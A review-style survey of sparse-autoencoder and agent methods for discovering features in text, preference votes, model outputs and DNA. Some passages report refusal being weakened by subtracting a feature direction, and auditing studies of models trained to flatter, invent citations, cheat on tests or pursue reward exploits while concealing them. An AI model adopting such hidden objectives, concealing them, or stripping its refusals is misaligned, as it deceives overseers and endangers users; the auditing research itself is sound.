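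Chat models receive special tokens that mark where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. In a simpler intervention, Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's only at those tokens. This closed the gap as much as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more. About 40% of the chat-only latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder were mainly active on these tokens, so some of the latents' effect may depend on where they act as much as on the concepts they represent. Names like "user states false information" fit the texts that activate particular latents, but adding the latents changed more than a thousand of them at once and was not a test of any individual name.

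A clean result doesn't show that fine-tuning created a concept. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new latent from an old one that has become active in different situations.

### Agents that propose and test features

Researchers have begun to automate the whole procedure. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built InterpAgent, a system of two language model agents. One looks for features and the other tries to explain them.

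The user asks for features related to a concept, such as Spanish, and the system assembles groups of prompts with and without it. The first agent tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the others. It corrects for testing many features by limiting the expected share of false discoveries, and drops features whose differences are significant but small. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The method requires labelled groups of prompts, so the agent finds features only for concepts that a user asks about. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

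The second agent proposes a description and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It scores the description on seven measures, looks at where it failed, and revises it. For one feature, the initial description mentioned only technology and troubleshooting, and every revision added that the text was in informal French. Matched prompts can expose an omission like this because they can change the language while keeping the subject the same.

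Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each initial description competed with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to chance, and GPT-4o mini's initial descriptions came first more often than chance would predict. The French example shows that revision can help, but the win rates don't show that it usually does. A fairer comparison would score only the initial and final descriptions, on prompts the agent hadn't used for its revisions.

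Steering is optional in InterpAgent and normally doesn't affect the ranking, so the system doesn't normally choose a description for its steering effect. In one demonstration, the user asked for a feature related to explosives. The system subtracted the top-ranked feature's direction from a Gemma chat model, and the model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request. As controls, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando checked that the model still answered harmless questions normally and still refused an unrelated illegal request. General damage to the model is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop in refusals.

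Many other directions might have had the same effect. The system subtracted this direction at 50 times its normal scale, and the demonstration shows the loss of refusal on a single prompt. An agent that can steer with one feature can easily repeat the experiment with a hundred random features at the same strength, and on more prompts about explosives. If few of the random features weakened refusal as much, that would be much stronger evidence that this feature contributes to refusal.

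## What has the workflow found that nobody had specified beforehand?

InterpAgent searches for features of a concept that its user supplies, so its results can't show what unsupervised discovery adds. Confirmed findings that nobody had asked for are better evidence, and these include the Upworthy and Congress hypotheses and the toxic persona latent. Researchers have also used SAEs to look for unexpected patterns in people's votes on chatbot answers, the outputs of new models, models with hidden behaviours, and DNA. They confirmed some of these patterns much more thoroughly than others, and in several cases a simpler method found the same thing.

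### Votes against refusals

Developers train chat models partly on preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses to a prompt. A reward model, which is trained on these choices, can predict which response people will prefer, but it doesn't explain why. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) looked for the reasons in seven datasets: votes from LMArena (a website where users compare answers from different models), votes on Reddit comments, and five collections called Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

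The method is a variant of HypotheSAEs. The SAE takes as input the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, and a latent is positive if the first response has more of some property and negative if the second does. Each dataset had its own SAE, with about four latents active for any pair. The SAEs had only 32 latents each because larger ones produced more redundant latents without predicting the votes better.

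GPT-5 wrote five candidate descriptions of each latent. For each description, a smaller model then read 300 held-out pairs and marked which response fitted it better. The researchers kept a latent only if the marks for its best description correlated significantly with its activation. On average, 19.6 of the 32 latents passed. The SAE made the patterns easier to name, since only 12.7 of 32 passed when the researchers replaced it with the embedding's highest-variance dimensions, and only 4.9 when they used the embedding's principal components.

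However, the test is fairly lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 latents, a correlation of about 0.18 passes. The average for the SAE latents was 0.33. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise users to read examples as well.

They then estimated how each latent affects the vote, using a regression that controls for the difference in length between the responses. These are some of the results, with the change in win rate in percentage points:

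| Dataset | Description of the latent | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | avoids sexual or intimate role-play | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
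| Reddit | makes a joke instead of giving advice | +3 | 11% |

The refusal latent had the largest effect on LMArena. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs that activated it strongly, they found that one response correctly refused a toxic request, the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. The researchers also checked whether the result for sexual role-play arose only because the responses that avoided it were refusals. The result remained after they controlled for the refusal latent, and also after they dropped every pair in which a language model judge found an explicit refusal.

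The judge found explicit refusals in only 8.8% of the pairs, but the refusal latent occurs in 16%. The latent probably also responds to evasive or partial answers, so the 31-point effect applies to this broader group and may differ from the effect of refusal alone.

Effects this large are unlikely to be due to chance, because the LMArena data came from two releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes and the search covered only 32 latents. A misleading name is a greater danger. Taken literally, the sustainability result means that the people who rated Community Alignment dislike environmental advice, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But in the examples, the responses brought up sustainability when the prompt had nothing to do with it, so the raters may have been objecting to irrelevance. A reward model trained on their votes could still learn to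 mark down environmental advice when someone has asked for it.

### Changing the votes

Movva and colleagues tested the refusal finding by swapping the winning and losing responses in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest activations of the latent, then training a reward model on the result. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe response in 8.9% of the safety questions on a standard benchmark, where guessing would score 25%. With 1,000 votes swapped, the score rose to 46.2%, and scores on other abilities stayed within the margin of error.

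This is good evidence that votes of this kind affect what a model learns. But swapping a vote both removes a bad example and adds one in which the refusal wins, so some of the improvement may come from the 1,000 added examples. Deleting the same pairs instead would separate the two effects. Once somebody suspects the problem, the repair doesn't require an SAE, because a language model judge can find refusals directly.

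The votes also affect LMArena's public rankings of models. When the researchers recalculated the ratings with the 1,000 votes swapped, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Other methods could find the pattern too. Researchers already knew that training on LMArena votes could make a model less safe, though not which votes were responsible. Zeng and colleagues also found many votes that conflicted with safety, by prompting language models and clustering their answers. Another prompting method, Inverse Constitutional AI, missed the pattern when Movva and colleagues ran it. They compared the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted the votes, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. With both sets in the same regression,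 the numbers fell to 34 and 21, so each method found things the other missed. The prompting method's features tended to be more general, such as answering the question with specifics.

### Differences between models

A developer who has trained a new model may want to know how its behaviour differs from the old one's, including in ways that no benchmark measures. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a way to do this with a general-purpose SAE. The researchers give both models the same prompts and pass all the responses through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, whose SAE has about 61,500 labelled latents. They count how many of each model's responses activate each latent, then write new labels for the 200 latents whose counts differ most. A language model summarises these in at most ten hypotheses, and a judge checks every response against each hypothesis.

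The SAE method was compared with two baselines that don't use an SAE. In both, a language model reads the two models' responses to each prompt and lists how they differ. One baseline has a language model summarise the lists, and the other clusters the differences and reports the most common. The baselines proposed smaller differences than the SAE on average, at two to eight times the cost.

The SAE method found that Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models, and invited further conversation 46 points more often. For example, one riddle described eggs in a carton but ended with a question about how many had left the "basket", and Grok-4 replied that the riddle had never mentioned a basket. The method also found that LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images as well as text, sometimes inserted stray words such as "nobody" into its answers. Few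 people would think to test for this problem.

The judge checked these hypotheses on the same responses that had suggested them, so the check could confirm differences that arose by chance. With about 1,000 prompts, that is very unlikely for differences this large, but more likely for small ones.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, repeated the comparison with 500 held-out prompts and an improved version of the clustering baseline. They also changed the measure. The earlier one was the difference in how often a behaviour appears, which combines how common the behaviour is with how reliably it distinguishes the models. Suppose one behaviour separates the models in 10% of the pairs and always points to the right model, while another applies to every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time. Both give a difference of 10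 points. Kempf and colleagues therefore reported two numbers for each hypothesis:

frequency = share of held-out pairs where the hypothesis applies

accuracy = share of those pairs where it points to the right model

The SAE method and the language model baseline did about equally well on both measures. The baseline's hypotheses described behaviour more broadly, and in most comparisons the judge accepted more of them when testing them on the data they came from.

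One comparison used a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it encouraged harmful actions. That hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the held-out prompts. Only the baseline detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google hadn't documented. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, which the SAE method described as more use of the pipe and hyphen characters. Only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation. The researchers confirmed both changes by searching the responses for the relevant symbols, which is a strong check because it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Tables had risen from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%,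 and equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

In the last comparison, the fine-tuned model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found this, because the assumption never appeared in the models' responses to these prompts.

Together, the two studies give little reason to think that comparing two models' outputs requires an SAE. An SAE's lower cost may still matter to someone who compares many models.

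### Words that one model predicts better

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for the kinds of words on which one language model does better than another, without listing the kinds in advance. It compares the probabilities that the models give to the words in a text, which their answers don't show directly. Researchers usually average these probabilities over a large body of text to get a single score.

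The researchers represented each word in about 80 million words of text by an embedding of the word in its context, followed by the probabilities that the two models had given it. Each representation had 770 numbers, so they gave the two probabilities extra weight to keep the SAE from ignoring them. The SAE had 3,000 latents, and the researchers kept those whose most strongly activating words showed a large enough gap between the two models' probabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the groups of words and checked the names, and the researchers corrected or discarded the bad ones by hand.

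The comparison of Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters left only 13 latents on the final list, three of which concern tabs in narrative text. The larger model was better at things like dialect and the layout of bibliographies. The comparison of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with its chat version was more surprising. The chat version predicted the text much worse overall, so an average score would have hidden that it did better on 17 of the 26 features, including "were" after "if you" and exclamation marks after emotional statements.

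All of these differences came from the text that the SAE had trained on. To test the features on new text, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings from their features for Llama and OLMo, another family of models, and predicted which 13-billion-parameter model would write each one more often. They had each model write without a prompt and kept 500 texts from each. Six of the eight predictions held at the 5% level. One of the two failures was "morrow", as in "to-morrow", which appeared in neither model's texts. In a sample of 5,000 texts, it appeared 20 times from Llama and never from OLMo, as they had predicted.

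They didn't correct for testing eight strings. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.00625, and only the results for tabs, commas and "https" would pass. Counting characters and words in the two sets of texts would have found these three differences without an SAE. The SAE added the context, such as tabs between lines of dialogue, but the test on free writing didn't check the contexts.

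Retraining the SAE from a different random start also gave a partly different list of features, though features with large gaps tended to come back. Tjuatja and Neubig suspect that each run finds a different subset of the real differences, and they suggest combining several runs. That would find more real differences but also give chance patterns more opportunities to appear, so testing on new text would matter more.

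### A phrase learned from training data

Researchers can also use the SAE with which they compared models' outputs to search a model's training data. Jiang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open model, and looked for latents in the prompts that tended to occur with particular latents in the responses. Latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in prompts often occurred alongside latents for "hope" in responses. When the researchers read the examples, they found that many solutions to mathematics problems ended with "I hope it is correct".

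The correlation was in the data, and Tulu might not have learned it. The researchers therefore wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers, such as whether a problem had several parts or mentioned a character. Tulu used the phrase, while a Llama model built on the same base never did. Coding problems with several parts and a character could also trigger the phrase, so Tulu had learned more than a link between the phrase and mathematics.

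The researchers then found the origin of the phrase in Tulu's documentation. The model that wrote the training examples had been told to format its answers this way. The training examples, the trained model's behaviour on new prompts, and the documented origin of the phrase all support the finding.

A language model that read the data in batches didn't find this correlation. In a separate test, the researchers planted a few odd combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, in a collection of 1,000 texts. The SAE found them, while the language model's success depended on the order of the texts. But a simpler method might have worked for Tulu. Counting repeated sentences in the responses would probably have turned up "I hope it is correct", although it wouldn't have shown which prompts trigger the phrase.

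Another of their hypotheses to pass a test on new prompts was that newer OpenAI models increasingly treat objects as people when they play a character. The researchers had GPT-4o write 185 role-play prompts and had a judge check the responses. The behaviour became more common from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, which did it almost every time.

### Hidden objectives

The patterns so far were all visible in texts, but an auditor may have the harder task of investigating a model that conceals what it has learned. In 2025 a group led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and not to admit that this was its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

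The exercise showed that people can uncover an objective nobody has told them about. But four teams and one model are too few to measure how much any single tool contributed, and auditors who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one.

They started from Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes four models for each behaviour. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It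 succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the hidden behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continued as plain text, outside the chat format. The next two best tools also generated many prompts, and reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three needs access to the model's internals. SAEs helped little for any of the four types of model.

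Sheshadri and colleagues describe one case where the SAE did help. A model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation activated latents about AI governance and criticism of government. These led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. The agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and in 1 of 16 without it. If the SAE made no difference, a gain this large would occur on any given model less than 1% of the time. But the researchers chose this model from 56 as an illustration, so the numbers alone are modest evidence. Three other tools did better on the same model, succeeding in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, and two of them needed only the model's outputs.

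In another case, the model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A latent can therefore point to the right subject without suggesting a specific hypothesis, so the auditor still has to think of a question that would expose the behaviour.

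The design of the SAE tool may explain part of its poor result. The tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the most active latents at each token, and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. It didn't compare the suspect model with the original Llama. An auditor who has an earlier version of a model could make a comparison like the one that led to the toxic persona latent, which would filter out the many latents that are equally active in both versions. *AuditBench* is therefore strong evidence against giving an agent a list of active latents, but weaker evidence against using SAEs to compare models.

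A better agent might also get more from the same clues. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the study appeared, and much stronger models are now available. Sheshadri and colleagues say that as agents become more capable, it may matter less how much of the work a tool does for them. But a better agent might also get more from the tools that already outperformed SAEs.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

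In biology, researchers can check a discovered feature by measuring it with an instrument, without asking a language model what a text means. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, for example, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model that Prima Mente had trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente had added a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the short fragments that circulate in the blood.

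Goodfire wanted to know what the classifier relied on. Probes showed that the model's activations encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment, so they couldn't show which mattered. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the same activations and used attribution to find the latents that contributed most to the diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers because earlier work on Alzheimer's disease had focused on methylation.

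They tested the idea with a simple classifier that used direct measurements of the fragments instead of Pleiades's activations. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. The test still depended partly on Pleiades, because they used its activations to help choose the length ranges. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements for each of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. To avoid keeping measurements that were selected by chance, they repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the data and kept only the 11 measurements selected in at least 90 of them.

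They then applied the classifier to 25 people from a separate study, who differed in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. They put methylation and estimates of which cells the fragments came from through the same procedure:

| Measurements used | AUC on the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
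| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so the classifier probably does better than guessing. The study is much too small to establish that length works better than methylation, since a gap of 0.23 between two such uncertain scores could well be chance. The gain from combining all three could well be chance too. The classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it doesn't simply detect any brain disease.

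A separate group is a better test than holding out some of the original 81 people, because clinics differ in how they collect and process blood. An artefact of one clinic's methods would be unlikely to help classify samples from the other. But an artefact common to both could still pass the test, for example if both studies handled patients' samples differently from healthy people's. Goodfire says that fragment length might reflect the disease or only a confounder, and that laboratory work would have to establish a biological mechanism.

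Cancer researchers already study fragment length for early detection, so someone might have tried it on Alzheimer's disease and made the discovery without an SAE. But Goodfire chose some of its length ranges with the help of Pleiades, so the results don't show how well length would have worked without the model. Someone would also have had to think of testing length, and the SAE gave Goodfire a reason to. Goodfire similarly describes the contribution as a way of deciding which hypotheses to test first, and is now testing this one on larger groups.

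## Which concepts does the workflow miss?

A held-out test can reject a candidate unrelated to the outcome, but it can't add a concept that nobody proposed. Suppose 100 concepts affect how often people click on headlines, and a discovery method proposes 15 of them along with 5 that have no effect. A perfect test would reject the 5 and keep the 15. False discoveries would fall from a quarter of the list to none, but 85 of the 100 real concepts would still be missing. A stricter test could only increase the number missing, by rejecting some of the 15.

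Omissions are also harder to notice than false discoveries. A researcher can count the candidates that fail the test, but the results don't show how many concepts never became candidates. Measuring omissions directly requires a dataset with known answers, like the Wikipedia categories that HypotheSAEs only partly recovered, or a judge that compares each list of concepts with the text, as in the HARP experiments. For most datasets, researchers have neither, so they have to work out at which step a concept could have been lost.

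### Rare concepts

An SAE has a fixed number of latents and can't give one to every concept in a large collection of texts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a theory of which concepts get one. (All three also worked on HypotheSAEs.) They assume that a language model builds the embedding f(x) of a text x by adding up a few directions from a large fixed set:

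f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each direction aᵢ stands for one atomic feature, such as being about cats, and zᵢ(x) is how strongly text x has that feature. The total number of features, M, is unknown, but each text has at most K of them. If the texts combine the features in enough different ways, no other set of directions can reproduce the embeddings exactly with fewer features per text, and a smaller set of directions would need at least twice as many features per text.

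A real SAE has far fewer than M latents. The theory's "recovery principle" concerns an SAE with m latents whose reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible. It recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of texts that have the feature, T(m) is the sum of these shares over every feature less common than the m-th, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. The reason is that an SAE could use its latents for the m most common features, and its error would then come only from the rest, in proportion to T(m). An SAE that distorted a feature much more common than T(m) would have too large an error to be close to the best.

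If the prevalence of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for about the √(m/C) most common features. If C were 1, an SAE with 256 latents would be sure to recover 16 features, and one with 4,096 latents would be sure to recover 64. These numbers are pessimistic, since Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features in simulations. The order in which features are recovered matters more than the number recovered. Features that are more common in the SAE's training data come first, whether or not they are related to the outcome, so a rare concept could double the click rate and still get no latent.

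Missing a rare concept matters more when there is more data. A concept found in one text in a thousand would appear in only about nine of the 8,800 held-out Upworthy headlines, too few for a test to confirm anything but a very large effect. In 200,000 Yelp reviews it would appear about 200 times, enough to confirm a difference of one star, which would be at least seven standard errors from zero.

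The theory also requires each feature to sometimes occur without each of the others. If every surprising headline also promised a video, an SAE couldn't separate the two features. An SAE can miss even a common concept if the model spreads it thinly over many directions, as Ma and colleagues' theorem about reasoning text implies.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings from two large models, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. The remaining 30% or so had no match in at least one larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal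 components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most, the figure was at most 15%. These results fit the theory, though they don't establish that atomic features exist.

### Absorption

A general latent can also fail to activate on some texts that it should, because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues named this absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". Both should activate on "lion". But if the direction of the "lion" latent already includes the direction for L, that latent can reconstruct the activations without the general one. Training for sparsity encourages this because fewer latents are active. The general latent then activates on words that start with L, except "lion".

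A label would probably leave out the exception. This does little harm when HypotheSAEs tests the label, because the annotator marks every text that fits it, including those the latent missed. The missed texts do more harm earlier, when the Lasso selects latents. Suppose a concept occurs in 600 texts and raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and more specific latents absorb half of those texts. The general latent still shows a difference of about 10 points, but because it now fires on only 300 texts, that difference is about 3.5 standard errors above zero instead of 4.9. The general latent might then miss the top twenty, and each specific latent might be too rare to reach it.

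One might expect this to get steadily worse in larger SAEs, which have more specific latents. Peng and colleagues predicted instead that general features would disappear and then return. With room for only one latent, an SAE can represent pets in general. With room for two, it does best with a latent for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", and no latent responds to all pets. With room for three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". They found this pattern for the prefix "a". The table gives the share of items with each two-letter prefix that activated the best latent for "a":

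| Latents in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

The SAE with 2,048 latents had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents per text as the largest one. The problem may therefore come more from the limit on active latents than from the total number of latents.

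For the headlines, Movva and colleagues combined a large SAE with a small one, because a large SAE alone might have a latent for a specific concept such as cheap cocktails during happy hour but none for prices in general. Combining the two improved their predictions on the validation data.

### Different random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, and a different start can produce a different list of candidates. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two random seeds and reported that training was robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same activations from Pythia-160M in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired latents across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if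 the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

Only 42% of the latents were shared, and 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2, but with smaller SAEs and an older training method, which also gave more overlap in the researchers' own tests. They don't think absorption is the main cause, because overlap fell when they allowed more active latents, which should reduce absorption.

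Unmatched latents had lower-scoring descriptions on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its high score, so it isn't typical. Still, someone studying legal texts could easily have wanted that latent and trained the SAE that lacked it.

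In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. They took the latents of one SAE and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent with a similar decoder direction. The average latent had a match in about 75% of them, but many latents came back in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. A few more runs are unlikely to recover a latent from the smaller group. If a latent has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, it has only a 23% chance of appearing at least once in five more runs.

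Unstable latents, which came back at most 5% of the time, were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their descriptions mostly concerned the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them and in 11% of the descriptions of stable latents. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the language model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

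This suggests that a researcher who uses a new seed loses few concepts that are important for reconstructing activations and predicting the next token. But a rare latent can matter very little for either and still be related to the outcome of a particular study.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span much the same region of the activation space. Each SAE seems to capture similar information there but divide it differently. In a text dataset, one run might therefore produce "mentions being shocked" where another produces "mentions an unexpected ending", and either could lead to a useful hypothesis. They then built SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs, and these SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary ones. Using them would make a list of hypotheses easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't help with rare concepts,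 since the latents that recur most often tend to represent more common concepts.

### Filtering by predictive power

A concept that has a latent can still fail to reach the test, because HypotheSAEs keeps only the latents that best predict the outcome. Carlson, whose method tests every latent that activates in the data, gives three objections to such a filter in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*:

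- It narrows the range of concepts, although breadth is the main reason to use an SAE.
- It gives the researcher another choice to make, and so another way to steer the result.
- It can remove a concept on which a treatment has a large effect, if the concept explains little of the variation in who received the treatment.

To illustrate the last objection, suppose half the people in an experiment receive a treatment that raises the share of answers mentioning prices from 45% to 55%, and the share containing some stock phrase from zero to 4%. The effect on mentions of prices is two and a half times as large. But mentioning prices explains only 1% of the variation in treatment, because so many untreated people mention them too, while the phrase explains 2%. A filter that ranks concepts by variation explained, and has room for only one more, would keep the phrase and drop prices.

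The objection about researchers' choices is weaker when they filter concepts on a discovery set and test them on held-out data. Those choices still affect which concepts they miss, but can't make a false concept more likely to pass the test.

### Relations that reverse between subgroups

A filter applied to the whole dataset can also miss a relation that has opposite directions in different parts of it. Suppose headlines phrased as questions win 60% of their pairs on political stories and 40% on other stories, and the two kinds of story are equally common. Overall, these headlines win half the time, so selecting the latent for questions would not improve a Lasso's predictions. A held-out test of the overall relation would also reject the concept if somebody proposed it.

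Xu and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this problem from summaries of bills in Congress. They divided bills on ten topics between two collections. Before 2011, five topics were in one collection and five in the other. After 2011 the topics swapped collections, so no topic distinguished the collections over the whole period.

For reversals they use the Lasso with products of latents and grouping variables, and for rare groups the version that subtracts group averages. These are the scores for matching the right answers, where 1 is perfect:

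| Selection rule | Relation reverses | Relevant group is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Lasso | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Lasso with products | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Averages subtracted, small groups reweighted | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Examples chosen using the right answers | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Each remedy helped only with the problem it was designed for. Products fail in rare groups because a product is above zero only for texts that both belong to the group and activate the latent, and very few do. A researcher must therefore judge which problem is more likely before choosing a rule.

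Xu and colleagues tested only the reweighting rule on real data, citing earlier work that found reversals to be rare in practice. They used speeches in Congress, divided into policy discussion and procedure, and transcripts of mathematics lessons, divided by how much time teachers spent managing behaviour. For each dataset, two experts rated the helpfulness of hypotheses that either the reweighting rule or the ordinary Lasso had produced, but not both. On a five-point scale, the average was 3.1 for the reweighting rule and 2.5 for the ordinary Lasso. In the lessons, one hypothesis from the ordinary Lasso was that teachers used language to enforce compliance, while one from the reweighting rule was that they had students explain concepts to one another in small groups. Each average covers only five hypotheses, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

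### Latents without a name

Carlson describes the usual problem with exploratory research as a streetlight effect, in which researchers measure what they already think is important. An SAE is meant to find patterns they didn't think to look for, but someone still has to describe each pattern, and one that nobody can describe is usually dropped. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, for example, an average of 12 out of 32 latents per dataset had no description that passed the check.

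Carlson's figures likewise show only findings whose labels score above 0.75 on held-out text. That cutoff comes from the median score of Claude's descriptions in an earlier study, so about half of them would have fallen below it. A latent can have a meaning even if its label scores low. The language model that wrote the label may have missed the pattern, as happened with the vague label for the Yelp latent about billing disputes. Or the label may be right, but the model judging it may have applied it badly. Carlson therefore treats the score as an underestimate of what the best possible judge would give.

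Researchers can still test an unnamed latent, because the test requires only its activations. Carlson's method works this way, and its statistical guarantee covers the three poorly labelled latents from the news-article experiment as fully as it would cover perfectly labelled ones. Researchers can also ablate an unnamed latent inside a language model and see whether the output changes.

The reply is correct about the statistics, but the result is hard to use. A researcher who knows only that latent 770 became more common can't tell whether the latent reflects a belief about inflation or the length of the answers, and so can't test rival explanations. Human annotators can't mark it in new texts. Other groups can check the result only with the same SAE, because an SAE trained from another seed may have no matching latent.

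Publishing such latents, with the texts that activate them most, would still be better than leaving them out. They show that the named findings are incomplete, and a person or a stronger language model may later recognise the pattern. Researchers would then need to test the new name on texts that nobody used to come up with it.

### Where HypotheSAEs loses predictive power

Movva and colleagues measured how much information about the outcome their system loses at each step. For each dataset, they trained four regressions to predict the outcome, each from a different input: the original embeddings, all the SAE's latents, the twenty selected latents, and the annotator's yes-or-no answers for the twenty named concepts. A drop in performance from one regression to the next shows where predictive information was lost, and this happened at a different step for each dataset.

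For the headlines, the largest drop in AUC, 0.08, came at the first step. A drop there is normally a reason to try a larger SAE, but larger ones didn't predict any better, perhaps because there were too few headlines to train them. More headlines might help, even ones without click rates.

For Yelp, R² fell little until the last step, where it dropped by 0.06. Movva and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the labels may be imperfect, GPT-4o-mini may apply them wrongly, or a yes-or-no answer may be too crude to replace an activation that varies in strength. Better labels would help only with the first.

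For the speeches in Congress, the only drop in predictive performance came from cutting 4,096 latents to twenty. The latents contained the information and the labels preserved it, but the outcome depended on more than twenty patterns. In that case, the researcher can ask for more hypotheses, as Movva's team did by asking for 100.

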